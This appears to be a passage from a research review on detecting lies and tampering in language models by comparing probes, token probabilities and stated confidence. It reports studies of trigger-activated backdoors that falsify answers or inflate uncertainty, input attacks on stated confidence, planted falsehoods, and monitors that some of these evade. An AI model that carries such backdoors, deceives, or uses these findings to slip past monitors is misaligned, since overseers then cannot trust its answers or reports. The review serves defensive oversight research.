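Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, tested this explanation on Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. The correlation between probe scores and entropy was at most 0.454, so entropy accounted for no more than about a fifth of their variation. Kumar then removed the part of the probe scores that entropy could predict, using the same kind of adjustment as a residual disagreement score, and the AUROC fell by at most 0.004.

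These probes therefore don't rely on entropy to work on the data they were built for. However, the test is less decisive than the tiny drop suggests. The probes started with an AUROC of at least 0.998, so they had more information than they needed, and losing one source would barely lower their score. The prompts also instructed the model to deceive, so the probes may have detected the instruction rather than the deception.

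The probes performed much worse when the model wrote in an unfamiliar style. Training them on several styles raised their average AUROC on unseen styles to about 0.98. A change of style could therefore make a narrowly trained probe differ greatly from the other readouts even when the model was not deceiving. The signal also did not lie along one direction, since a probe limited to a single dimension reached an AUROC of only 0.61 to 0.80, while probes with five or more dimensions recovered the signal.

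*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) is further evidence against the entropy explanation. It studied truth probes on models that lie when instructed to, and found that some probes invert, ranking false answers above true ones. Mistral-7B lied on every relevant trial and its probe still reached an AUROC of 0.970, while the probes for other models that lied every time scored 0.000. Uncertainty did not account for the difference, since Mistral was slightly more certain of its answers than a Llama model whose probe inverted.

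An inverted probe is worse than a useless one. At an AUROC of 0.000, the activations separate true from false perfectly, but an overseer who trusts the original labels will read every lie as the truth. The probe's score would then match the model's confident answer, so comparing the two would not flag the lie. The inversion can also be abrupt. In two of three training runs, the AUROC was still 1.000 at some checkpoints where the model lied more than 98% of the time, and it fell below 0.1 within two checkpoints of its first drop.

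### Are lies as consistent as truths?

Chauhan's scheme places lies among the errors that a model repeats with high token probability. That is plausible when the model is promoting a particular falsehood. For example, a model hiding a failed test will keep saying that the test passed. But a model instructed to answer incorrectly can usually choose from several falsehoods. On a question with four options, a model that picked one of the three wrong ones at random would have an entropy of 1.10, compared with 0 for a model that always told the truth. A yes-or-no question has only one false answer, so lies and truths could be equally consistent.

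None of these studies sampled repeated lies and repeated truths from a model and compared how well the answers within each group agreed. The closest evidence comes from Asad and colleagues, who measured the token probability of the model's final answer before and after instructing it to give a credible falsehood.

| Benchmark | Qwen: neutral → falsehood | GPT-OSS: neutral → falsehood | GLM: neutral → falsehood |
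|---|---|---|---|
| ThoughtCrime | 0.97 → 0.79 | 0.98 → 0.97 | 0.94 → 0.94 |
| DeceptionBench | 0.66 → 0.63 | 0.91 → 0.91 | 0.85 → 0.88 |
| MASK | 0.80 → 0.73 | 0.94 → 0.91 | 0.85 → 0.86 |

Only Qwen on ThoughtCrime had a large drop. Over whole responses, telling the models to be wrong raised GPT-OSS's entropy on all three benchmarks but lowered Qwen's on ThoughtCrime, so deception has no consistent effect there either.

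These probabilities are a poor substitute for sampling because the model wrote its reasoning before its final answer. Once the model has settled on a particular lie in its reasoning, the final answer is highly predictable, but in another sample it might settle on a different lie, and that answer would be just as predictable. The figures also average over deceptive and non-deceptive answers, and cover only the responses in which the researchers could locate the final answer.

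The password-locked and circuit-broken models, by contrast, both gave their wrong answers with low confidence, and those answers would probably vary more from sample to sample. Checking consistency across samples might then reveal a problem, but the inconsistent answers would look much like those of a model that lacked the relevant knowledge. Telling the two cases apart would still require an internal readout such as the recognition probe.

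## What the readouts show when someone tampers with the model, its input or its output

The disagreement between readouts was most useful for confident lies, where the output looked normal but the activations still favoured the truth. Tampering by an outsider may not preserve that contrast. The second premise needs to be tested separately for tampering with the weights, the input and the output.

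### A backdoor that changes only the uncertainty

In *Uncertainty is Fragile*, Zeng, Jin and colleagues (2024) used a backdoor to change language models' confidence without changing their answers. Researchers had already made similar changes to image classifiers. The team tested four models with 7 to 34 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions with six options. The models behaved normally unless the trigger was present. The trigger spread the probability almost evenly over the options but left the original choice slightly ahead, so the answer stayed the same.

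If a clean model gives its choice a probability of 0.90 and each of the other five options 0.02, the entropy is 0.49. If the trigger changes these probabilities to 0.20 and 0.16 each, the entropy rises to 1.79, almost the maximum for six options, but the model still picks the same option.

The researchers counted the attack as a success on any question where the uncertainty rose, however slightly. By that standard, the simplest trigger worked on 100% of questions for three models and 97.2% for the fourth. Its success rate on Mistral-7B fell to 76.8% when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, and to 57.2% on medical exam questions.

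Zeng and colleagues measured only quantities computed from the option probabilities, so we have to infer how the attack would affect the other readouts. In the example, the token probability of the chosen option falls from 0.90 to 0.20. Sampling consistency would also fall, because random samples would match the top option only about 20% of the time. P(True) might move towards 0.5 if the trigger were in the prompt, because it is also a choice between lettered options, and the backdoor carried over from questions with six options to questions with four.

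Stated confidence could well have stayed high, since it depended only loosely on token probability in Gemma. A truth probe might also have been unaffected if the training mainly changed the last layers. The gap would then be large, and the second premise would hold. But this would be a fairly easy case, because nobody designed the backdoor to keep the readouts in agreement.

### Backdoors that make the answer false

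A backdoor that changes the answer is more dangerous. Asad and colleagues tested twelve combinations of model and trigger on yes-or-no questions. The triggers were a female first name, an informal greeting and a morning timestamp. For each combination, they asked 200 questions with the trigger and 200 without.

The researchers kept a combination only if the model was at least 90% accurate without the trigger, was at most 60% accurate with it, and gave both confidence reports often enough. Six combinations qualified and gave 877 false answers in total. Three of the rejected backdoors cut accuracy with the trigger to between 5% and 7%. Two of these were in Mistral models that almost never gave the requested confidence reports, and the third was in a Qwen model that often put its belief under the wrong heading. An overseer could notice a missing readout, but harmless fine-tuning can also make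 a model ignore formatting requests.

The table compares correct answers to clean questions with false answers to triggered ones. The gap is commitment minus belief, and the last column shows how well low belief separated the two groups.

| Model and trigger | Belief: false | Gap: correct | Gap: false | Token probability: correct | Token probability: false | AUROC of low belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
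| Gemma 3 27B, female name | 0.84 | −0.03 | −0.02 | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| Gemma 3 27B, timestamp | 0.60 | −0.02 | +0.14 | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, greeting | 0.55 | −0.09 | +0.11 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, timestamp | 0.58 | −0.07 | +0.07 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, greeting | 0.45 | −0.11 | 0.00 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, female name | 0.87 | −0.11 | −0.09 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.53 |

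In the first five combinations, low belief and low commitment both helped identify the false answers, with AUROCs between 0.62 and 0.85. Token probability often did better, with AUROCs between 0.70 and 0.98. All of these readouts changed, although reported belief in these answers was far higher than other models' reported belief in falsehoods they produced on request.

The averages combine high and low belief values. Gemma's belief in its timestamp-triggered answers averaged 0.60, but 48% of those answers were in the top two of the ten belief categories, so the rest must have averaged about a third. Perhaps the training changed what the model treats as true on some questions and only its output on others.

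The readout that moved most also varied. For Qwen with the greeting trigger, the AUROC was 0.85 for belief and 0.70 for token probability. For Gemma with the timestamp, it was 0.81 for belief and 0.98 for token probability. If the scores roughly follow bell curves, belief fell about 0.7 standard deviations further than token probability in the Qwen model, while token probability fell about 1.7 standard deviations further than belief in the Gemma model. A disagreement score for these two readouts would therefore move in opposite directions in the two models, and an alarm triggered by a gap in only one direction would miss one of the backdoors. Checking each readout against its own baseline would work better.

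These AUROCs do not show that an overseer could tell a backdoor from an honest mistake, because the comparison group contains only correct answers. Confidence also tends to be lower on honest mistakes. The six models made 44 mistakes on clean questions, too few for a useful comparison.

None of the readouts tested could be distinguished from guessing on the Qwen model with the female-name trigger. The AUROCs were 0.53 for belief, 0.50 for commitment and 0.45 for token probability. The model was wrong on 94% of the triggered questions, and its average belief in those false answers was 0.87, compared with 0.89 for its correct answers to clean questions. Belief also stayed high with the other female-name backdoor in the table, but two cases are too few to show that female-name triggers differ from other triggers.

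### Why a false answer the model treats as true leaves no gap

Each readout depends on what the model has learned, and none involves checking the answer against outside facts. A gap between readouts can therefore show that the model's answer conflicts with something else in the model, but not that the answer is false.

Suppose a model has learned that Oslo is the capital of Norway. An instruction to deny this changes the model's answer but not the learned fact, so its reported belief falls when it evaluates the answer against that fact. Now suppose that training has replaced the fact whenever a trigger is present. When the trigger appears, the model would sincerely answer "no" if asked whether Oslo is the capital. Token probability is then high because the wording is predictable. Reported belief is also high because the model evaluates the answer using the same altered fact, and repeated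 samples would probably agree. A truth probe could help only if it used information that the training had left intact.

The false answers in this study are consistent with that explanation. Nobody instructed the models to lie or report high confidence, and their written reasoning usually presented the false answer as correct. GPT-5 Nano, which looked for attempts to mislead, flagged only 11% to 25% of the false answers in the six combinations. Most of these answers are therefore closer to implanted misconceptions than to lies.

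The altered fact may still depend on the trigger. Without it, the Qwen model with the female-name trigger answered 97% of questions correctly. If an overseer showed the model one of its false answers in a new conversation without the trigger, its reported belief in that answer might well drop. The published backdoor results don't include this test. Copying the user's question word for word could carry the trigger into the new conversation, so an overseer who didn't know the trigger would have to reword the whole message. But rewording also corrected many honest errors in the study of semantic illusions, so a changed verdict wouldn't prove that the model had a backdoor.

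### Attacks that lower stated confidence

An attacker who cannot change a model's weights may still be able to change its input. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (Obadinma and Zhu, 2025) tests whether small changes to the input that roughly preserve its meaning can lower a model's stated confidence.

Attacks can lower a model's stated confidence, but the effect is uneven. Across Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5, two of the attacks lowered stated confidence on 29% and 43% of questions. Confidence fell by about 18 points on those questions, but by an average of only 6 and 8 points over all questions. The two attacks also changed 22% and 42% of the answers that had been correct. On two larger models, GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, the average falls were between 4 and 7 points.

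An appendix compares stated confidence with token confidence, here the probability of the chosen option relative to the others. The table gives averages for Llama-3-8B, with the range over four attacks.

| Question set | Stated confidence: before | Stated confidence: after | Token confidence: before | Token confidence: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 87.1% | 80.9–85.7% | 94.0% | 92.6–94.0% |
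| MedMCQA (medical exams) | 87.6% | 83.1–86.1% | 85.5% | 79.2–84.5% |
| StrategyQA (yes-or-no reasoning) | 43.2% | 20.3–26.7% | 92.3% | 92.8–95.7% |

Obadinma and Zhu conclude that the attacks widen the mismatch between the two readouts. The StrategyQA results support this strongly, since the average gap grew from 49 points to between 67 and 75. The gap grew by at most 5 points on TruthfulQA and at most 2 on MedMCQA, where two of the attacks made it slightly smaller.

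The reported rank correlations between the two readouts fell in 7 of the 12 combinations of attack and question set and rose in the other 5, showing no clear pattern. The correlations were unstable even before the attacks. On StrategyQA, they ranged from −0.52 to 0.07 in four runs with nearly identical average confidence. The change in the average gap is therefore better evidence than the correlations.

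Even the large effect on StrategyQA would be hard to use in an alarm. The attacks had no effect on most questions, but on the 25% to 37% where they worked, they lowered stated confidence by 61 to 70 points, so confidence on those questions must have started high. Since the average without an attack was only 43, the remaining questions must have averaged about 35 or less. Low stated confidence alongside high token confidence was therefore already common without tampering, and a successfully attacked answer would look much like many untampered ones.

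Here an overseer should, if possible, measure the change on a particular question. An overseer who kept a trusted copy of the question could ask it again and see that stated confidence had dropped from, say, 90% to 25%, even if 25% was ordinary for the question set. This check would fail if the attacker had altered the trusted copy too.

Stated confidence also changed little in response to damage that did not specifically target it. As the researchers removed more words from the questions, answers changed more often, but average confidence stayed within 15 points of its original level even with most of the words gone. Unchanged stated confidence is therefore weak evidence that the input is intact.

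Tampering with the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a user's message, caused the largest average fall, 29.5 points. Because such tampering affects every conversation that uses the prompt, a monitor that tracked daily averages would probably detect a moderate shift that one judging each answer separately might miss.

Common defences helped little, and some disturbed the readout they were meant to protect. One defence, which randomly changes the prompt, altered stated confidence on at least 71% of questions that nobody had tampered with. An overseer who used it would need to collect the baseline with the defence switched on.

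All of these attacks were designed to make the model sound less sure. Attacks that raise stated confidence can't change it as much, because it is usually already near its maximum. If the model already gives a false answer confidently, an attacker doesn't need a second attack to make the answer sound convincing.

### Misleading instructions and planted falsehoods

Other attackers try to change the model's answer, and any change in its confidence is a side effect. In *Injecting Falsehoods*, Fastowski, Prenkaj and colleagues (2025) studied an attacker who intercepts the user's question and adds text to it before it reaches the model. They tested seven models and kept only questions that each model had answered correctly. They then added a misleading instruction, a false statement about the topic, or an unrelated statement.

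On average, the misleading instruction made 55.3% of the answers wrong, the false statement 42.9% and the unrelated statement 26.3%. The effect on token probability did not follow the same order. The next table gives the average token probability for three of the models on HotpotQA, a set of factual questions, with the share of wrong answers in brackets.

| Model | No tampering | Misleading instruction | False statement | Unrelated statement |
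|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Nemo 12B | 0.82 | 0.67 (41% wrong) | 0.80 (46% wrong) | 0.76 (34% wrong) |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.93 | 0.81 (68% wrong) | 0.92 (61% wrong) | 0.90 (42% wrong) |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.87 | 0.77 (52% wrong) | 0.91 (69% wrong) | 0.87 (33% wrong) |

The misleading instruction lowered token probability in all three models. The false statement barely changed it in two models and raised it in the third, Phi-3.5-mini, even though more than two thirds of that model's answers became wrong.

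This is probably because a model told to answer wrongly can choose among several wrong answers, whereas a model given a false statement can copy the answer it contains. These replies were only one to three words long, so the models could not first settle on a falsehood in written reasoning, as they could in the confidence study by Asad and colleagues. The results suggest that if each question were sampled repeatedly, requested lies would vary more than true answers, while answers copied from a planted falsehood would vary about as much as true ones.

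Fastowski and colleagues also found that, among the tampered questions, wrong answers were generally less certain than right ones. They used this to build detectors that predict from three measures of token uncertainty whether someone has tampered with the question. Detectors trained for one kind of tampering did well, with average AUROCs of 0.95 for the instruction, 0.87 for the false statement and 0.89 for the unrelated statement. A general detector for all three reached only 0.59.

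The general figure matters more to an overseer who doesn't know what the attacker will do, and it is suspiciously low. If each kind of tampering left a distinct trace, one classifier should be able to learn all three without losing most of its accuracy. The specialised detectors may therefore rely partly on something other than these traces. One possible reason, which the researchers raise, is that their untampered examples contained only correct answers. A detector could do well on such data by recognising wrong answers, but in real use it would then also flag mistakes that tampering didn't cause.

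The study did not measure stated confidence or use a probe. A belief report would probably fall after the misleading instruction, as it did when Asad and colleagues asked for falsehoods. It would more likely stay high after a planted false statement, as it might with a forged encyclopedia article.

A better test is to remove the added text and ask the question again. Every model in the study had answered the original question correctly, so this would usually bring back the right answer. But a changed answer is suspicious only if the added text was not supposed to change it. Companies give models retrieved documents because the documents can correct them, and a genuine correction would look the same in this test as a forged one.

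### Words altered in the output

Someone with access to the software that runs a model can change a word in its reply while the model is still writing. The model then reads the changed word as part of its own text and continues from there, so in principle it has a chance to detect the tampering. It has no such chance if the edit is made after the reply is complete.

In *Sleight of Word Benchmark*, Cetoli (2026) tampered with the output of 19 open models with roughly 2 to 72 billion parameters. The models answered 100 simple questions, and software replaced each "the" they wrote with an unrelated word such as "scarf" or "canoe". Each model went through 10,100 trials.

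The benchmark measures surprisal, the negative logarithm of a token's probability. A token with probability 0.90 has a surprisal of 0.11, and one with probability 0.50 has a surprisal of 0.69. Cetoli compared the average surprisal of the eight tokens after each altered word with the average for an untampered answer to the same question. The average after altered words was higher in all 19 models, by 0.06 to 0.54. This means the geometric mean of those tokens' probabilities was 6% to 42% lower than in the untampered answer.

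The replies themselves seldom identified the cause. Depending on the model, between 1% and 46% of replies included a remark that a word was odd. Fewer than 0.1% of all replies stated that a word had been substituted, and the rate for any single model was at most 1.3%. In 62% to 97% of replies, the text became incoherent or repetitive, or kept returning to the odd word.

When a model did mention the odd word in its reply, it usually gave an innocent explanation, such as a typo, a joke or a mistake in the user's question. When asked how many days are in a week, one Qwen model gave the right number followed by "Rowboat", then said it had meant to write "That's all!" Such explanations could mislead an overseer who relied on the model's account of what had gone wrong.

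Across all 19 models, the rank correlation between the rise in surprisal and how often the model remarked on the odd word is almost exactly zero. Surprisal rose most in gpt-oss-20B, which remarked on the word in 13% of replies. It rose only a third as much in Qwen2.5-14B, which did so in 46%. The probabilities and the text therefore give separate information about tampering, as the second premise requires, though remarking on an odd word isn't the same as stating a confidence level.

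The rise in surprisal does not by itself show that the model represents the odd word as tampering, because an odd word makes the next words harder to predict either way. A typo would probably have a similar effect. The measure also compares the tokens after each altered word with the average over a whole clean answer, rather than with the same positions in that answer, so part of the difference may come from where "the" tends to appear.

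An attacker would also have little reason to insert "canoe" into a sentence. Replacing one plausible year with another would do more harm and probably disturb the following words less. In that case, the altered token may be the best evidence. The benchmark leaves this token out of the surprisal measure because the model did not choose it, but an overseer could compute its probability. If the model had given the inserted year a probability of 0.001, that value would stand out but barely lower the average of a long reply. A monitor for altered output should therefore look at the lowest token probabilities as well as the average.

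### Which readouts move under each kind of tampering

Token probability appears in nearly every row of the table partly because all five studies measured it. None of them tested sampling consistency or a truth probe under tampering, so they don't show how well a probe works when compared with the output or with a belief report, the two comparisons that seem most promising for a false answer.

| Kind of tampering | Readouts that move | Readouts that stay | Main readouts not tested |
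|---|---|---|---|
| Weights: backdoor that changes uncertainty only | Token probability; by implication, sampling consistency | None shown | Stated confidence, probe |
| Weights: backdoor that makes answers false, five combinations | Belief, commitment and token probability, by varying amounts | None consistently | Sampling consistency, probe |
| Weights: the same, Qwen2.5 72B with a female name | None | Belief, commitment, token probability | Sampling consistency, probe |
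| Input: attack on stated confidence, StrategyQA | Stated confidence, on about a third of questions | Token probability, on average | Sampling consistency, probe |
| Input: the same, TruthfulQA and MedMCQA | Stated confidence and sometimes token probability, by a few points | Neither consistently | Sampling consistency, probe |
| Input: misleading instruction | Token probability | None shown | Stated confidence, sampling consistency, probe |
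| Input: planted false statement | None consistently | Token probability, in most cases | Stated confidence, sampling consistency, probe |
| Output: word altered during writing | Token probability of the words that follow | None shown | Stated confidence, sampling consistency, probe |
| Output: text edited afterwards | None | All readouts taken from the original answer | None; compare the displayed text with the server's copy |

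## How much a second readout adds when errors are shared

In the Qwen model with the female-name backdoor, belief, commitment and token probability all stayed near their usual levels on false answers, so comparing them revealed nothing. This is an extreme case of shared error, in which readouts rate the same bad answer as good. Comparing two readouts exposes an error only when one makes it and the other doesn't, so the value of a second readout depends on how often both are wrong about the same answers, as well as on how accurate each one is.

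### The shared-error rate

Here, a "reader" is any procedure that accepts or rejects a claim, such as a model's yes-or-no output or a probe score with a cutoff. For a set of false claims, p₁ and p₂ are the shares that the first and second readers accept, and B is the share that both accept.

If the errors were independent, B would equal p₁ × p₂. The covariance of the errors is the amount by which B differs from this product. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives the error correlation, ρ. A yes-or-no event with probability p has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)), so

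ρ = (B − p₁p₂) / √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

and therefore

B = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use this formula and call B the rate of false agreement. The error rates also limit B directly. Two readers cannot share more errors than the better one makes, and they must share some if their error rates add up to more than 100%:

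max(0, p₁ + p₂ − 1) ≤ B ≤ min(p₁, p₂)

Suppose one reader wrongly accepts 10% of false claims and a better one accepts 5%. The last column of the table is 1 − B / min(p₁, p₂), the share of the better reader's errors that the other reader exposes by disagreeing.

| Overlap of the errors | Error correlation | Both accept the false claim | Better reader's errors exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | 0.5% | 90% |
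| Partly shared | 0.3 | 2.5% | 51% |
| As large as possible | 0.69 | 5% | 0% |

Each reader's accuracy is the same in all three rows, but the number of undetected errors varies tenfold. In the last row, the readers disagree on 5% of the false claims, but the better reader rejects all of those, so an overseer who used it alone would catch the same false claims.

The correlation cannot exceed 0.69 here because the weaker readout makes some errors that the better one doesn't. A correlation of 0.3 is therefore more than two fifths of the maximum.

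The same formula applies to true claims that both readers wrongly reject. If each reader rejects 10% of true claims, the two disagree on 18% of those claims when their errors are independent, but on only 12.6% when the correlation is 0.3. Independent errors therefore expose more bad answers but also cause more false alarms on good ones, which is the tension between the first two premises.

### Knight and Leveson's test of independence

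Software engineers faced this problem decades ago with N-version programming, in which several people write a program from the same specification and the system runs all the versions and takes the majority output. If two programs each fail on one input in a thousand and their failures are independent, both will fail on only one input in a million.

Knight and Leveson published the classic test of that assumption, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, in 1986. They had students at two universities write 27 programs without discussing the work with one another. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. After every program had passed 200 random tests, the researchers ran them all on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a trusted reference program.

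The programs were individually very reliable. Six of the 27 never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs. If they had failed independently at those rates, two or more would be expected to fail together on about 126 inputs. They did so on 1,255, about ten times as many, and on two of those inputs eight programs failed at once.

Using two universities did not prevent this, since the common faults identified in a first analysis all involved programs from both. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. The mistake caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program also failed on all 37 of those inputs. Comparing the two programs would therefore not have exposed any of the 37, as in the last row of the table above.

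Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so people working separately make mistakes in the same places. They conclude that N-version programming may be less reliable than it would be if the versions failed independently, not that it is useless. Some proponents of N-version programming attacked the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of misdescribing it.

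AI coding agents have since produced a similar result. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the same specification to five agent systems running 23 models, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the initial tests. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if their failures were independent.

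Majority voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. However, one program with 10,469 failures accounted for more than half of the single-program average. The 95th percentile barely changed, falling from 429 failures for single programs to 419 for groups, which was also the most failures any group had. Voting removed the mistakes that one program made alone but left those that many programs shared. The most common shared mistake was computing the circle that passes through three points when the specification required the smallest circle that contains them.

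Programs from a single model share even more failures. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which is 44% of the gain expected if failures were independent. When all the programs came from one model, voting achieved less than 30% of that expected gain.

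It is also hard to show that two safeguards fail independently. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that experiments cannot justify assuming independence when the required failure rates are extremely low. Tests of deception detectors have a milder version of this problem because they contain few deceptive cases. For example, the test of false claims in *AgentDecept* had 37 deceptive runs. If two detectors never missed the same deceptive run, the true rate of shared misses could still be as high as about 8%, at 95% confidence.

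### Outputs and probes across fifteen models

Gorbett and colleagues measured shared errors in 15 open models from five families, with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters. The models judged claims from five datasets on simple facts, popular misconceptions, questions about a passage, whether one text implies another, and the sentiment of film reviews.

The researchers read each model in two ways. The output reader uses the probability of "Yes" when they ask the model whether a claim is true. The probe reader applies a linear probe to the final layer's activations. They trained one version of the probe by logistic regression and another, called mass-mean, by subtracting the average activations for false claims from those for true claims. They paired the models and counted how often both readers classified the same false claim as true, across 498 combinations of model pair and dataset.

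At the ordinary cutoff, two outputs both accepted the same false claim 30.2% of the time. Much of this overlap came from a bias towards "Yes", since two outputs that accept almost everything will share almost all their errors. For a fairer comparison, the researchers moved each output's cutoff until the output accepted as many claims as the corresponding probe.

| | Outputs, adjusted | Mass-mean probes |
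|---|---|---|
| Both accept the false claim | 13.3% | 9.1% |
| Part expected from independent errors | 9.3% | 5.4% |
| Part added by correlation | 4.0% | 3.7% |
| Average error correlation | 0.25 | 0.28 |

Using probes cut false agreement by about a third, almost entirely because they were more accurate than the outputs. Their errors were at least as correlated as the outputs' errors. With logistic probes, false agreement also fell, from 14.5% to 8.8%, even though the correlation rose by 0.12.

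The probes had an advantage because they were trained on labelled claims and the outputs were not. The gain also varied. Mass-mean probes cut false agreement on popular misconceptions from 21.0% to 10.2%, but made no clear difference on simple facts and did slightly worse than outputs on questions about a passage.

On average, disagreement between two probes exposed 43% of the better probe's errors for mass-mean probes and 39% for logistic probes, so the other probe shared more than half of those errors. Errors were positively correlated in every combination for mass-mean probes and in 89% of combinations for logistic probes. The worked example's row for independent errors is therefore a poor guide to what an overseer should expect.

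### Pairing models from different families

Pairing models from different developers lowered the average error correlation but did little to reduce false agreement. With mass-mean probes, the correlation fell from 0.36 to 0.26 and false agreement fell from 9.8% to 8.9%. With logistic probes, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but false agreement rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

The formula shows why the benefit is small. If two readers each wrongly accept 20% of false claims, both accept the same 9.8% of false claims when their errors have a correlation of 0.36, and the same 8.2% when the correlation is 0.26. Reducing both error rates from 20% to a little over 17% would have the same effect with the correlation still at 0.36.

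Choosing the pair of readers with the least correlated errors can be harmful, because weak readers' errors may be less correlated just because they are more varied. On simple facts, the least correlated pair had a false-agreement rate of 4.9%, compared with 0.6% for the best pair. On questions about a passage, the rates were 12.8% and 6.3%. An overseer should therefore measure the shared-error rate on relevant examples rather than rely on the developers' names or the correlation alone.

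### A lower bound that needs no answer key

Measuring the shared-error rate normally requires knowing which claims are false. Gorbett and colleagues found a way to measure part of it without that knowledge, using pairs of claims where exactly one is true, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72."

A reader that accepts two contradictory claims must be wrong about one of them. If two readers each accept both claims, they share an error, and we know this without checking which claim is false. The fraction of pairs on which this happens is called the consistency floor, because the shared-error rate cannot be lower.

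Suppose two readers judge 100 such pairs, and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. In 6 of those 10, both also accept the true claim, so the shared-error rate is 10% and the consistency floor is 6%. In the other 4 pairs, at least one reader accepts the false claim and rejects the true one. Without an answer key, these 4 look the same as pairs on which both readers are right.

The shared-error rate also has an upper bound, which is the share of pairs on which the readers accept at least one claim in common. If they do so on 90 of the 100 pairs, the rate lies between 6% and 90%. Gorbett and colleagues prove that unlabelled verdicts alone cannot narrow this range. When both readers accept exactly one claim in common, the overseer observes the same verdicts whether that claim is true or false, and so cannot tell a correct agreement from a shared error.

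The floor accounted for between 30% and 78% of false agreement for the adjusted outputs, depending on the dataset, and between 5% and 77% for the probes. It was least useful with mass-mean probes on questions about a passage, where both probes labeled the false claim true and the true claim false in 73% of their shared errors. Training a probe on both claims in each pair encourages consistent labels, so this training can remove the contradictions without removing the errors.

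This limits the method's value for detecting deception. A model that firmly gives the wrong year for a treaty will probably also reject the right year, and a backdoor or a misconception could have the same effect. A low floor therefore shows that the readers seldom contradict themselves together, but their rate of shared error could still be high. The method also depends on well-formed pairs, since two claims that are both true would produce a false count.

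Gorbett and colleagues also tried to identify which of the accepted claims were false. A detector trained on both models' activations reached an average AUROC of 0.82 on the claims that two mass-mean probes had accepted. But a detector trained on just one model's activations did as well, and the logistic truth probes, trained with ordinary true-or-false labels, reached 0.90. The shared errors were therefore detectable, but using more accurate probes worked better than adding a second model's activations.

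On datasets outside its training data, the detector's AUROC fell to about 0.65. A simpler score reached 0.77. It is based on how close the less certain of two logistic probes was to its cutoff, and it needs no labels beyond those used to train the probes. An overseer could use such a score to choose some answers on which the readouts agree for review, as well as the disagreements.

### Nine judges and two effective votes

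Many developers use panels of language models to judge other models' answers. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much independent information such a panel provides. For each of 1,000 pairs of sentences, nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence implied the other, contradicted it or did neither. The answer key was the majority view of 100 human annotators.

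Kohli converts the average error correlation ρ among k judges into an effective number of votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

The nine judges had an average error correlation of 0.391, so the panel was equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent votes. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could not raise this above about 2.6.

The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge 71.8%. On a second dataset, the best judge was right 84.2% of the time and the panel 77.7%. All the judges agreed on 319 of the sentence pairs, but they were wrong on 9.1% of those. Kohli calculates that independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02%.

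Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.456. In each of the three most strongly correlated pairs, the two judges came from different families, which is further evidence that judges from different developers can still make similar errors.

Some of these errors are debatable, because people disagree about some of the sentence pairs in the dataset. But the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes on pairs where at least 80% of annotators agreed, and 1.99 on a different task with fixed answers.

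Panels can do better when they use more than a simple vote. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026) combines the models' full answer probabilities and learns how much weight to give each model without using an answer key. The combination was right 76.9% of the time, 2.0 percentage points more than its best member. But its confidence averaged 99.1%, far above its accuracy, and its members shared wrong answers more often than they would if their errors were independent. Treating correlated agreement as separate evidence can produce this kind of overconfidence, so a combination's confidence can be unreliable even when its answers improve.

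### More guards, or a different question

A guard model is a classifier that labels conversations as safe or unsafe. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested whether guards detect kinds of misbehaviour absent from their training data. The seven test sets included jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety training), extreme flattery, scheming and lies about using software tools.

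The researchers compared one guard with an ensemble of five, using the ensemble's highest score. They also paired a single guard with detectors of unusual input. One measures perplexity, or how unpredictable the conversation's wording is to a model trained on safe conversations. Another measures how far the guard's activations are from those it produces on safe training conversations. The table gives results for guards based on Gemma 2 9B, with each threshold set so that 1% of ordinary safe conversations trigger a false alarm.

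| Monitor | Unfamiliar misbehaviour caught | False alarms on harmless Swahili conversations |
|---|---|---|
| One guard | 38.8% | 0.0% |
| Five guards | 37.1% | 0.0% |
| One guard and perplexity | 43.1% | 10.9% |
| One guard and activation distance | 44.8% | 98.4% |
| One guard and both detectors | 45.7% | 97.8% |

Four extra guards made the monitor slightly worse. Feng and colleagues attribute this to the guards' outputs being strongly correlated. Taking the highest score among the guards also raises the scores of safe conversations, so the threshold has to rise to keep false alarms at 1%. The higher threshold can cancel any benefit unless the extra guards catch something new.

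The detectors of unusual input helped because they estimate whether a conversation is unfamiliar, while a guard estimates whether it is unsafe. The activation detector uses the same network as the guard. In this test, taking a different measurement from one model was more useful than taking the same measurement from five models.

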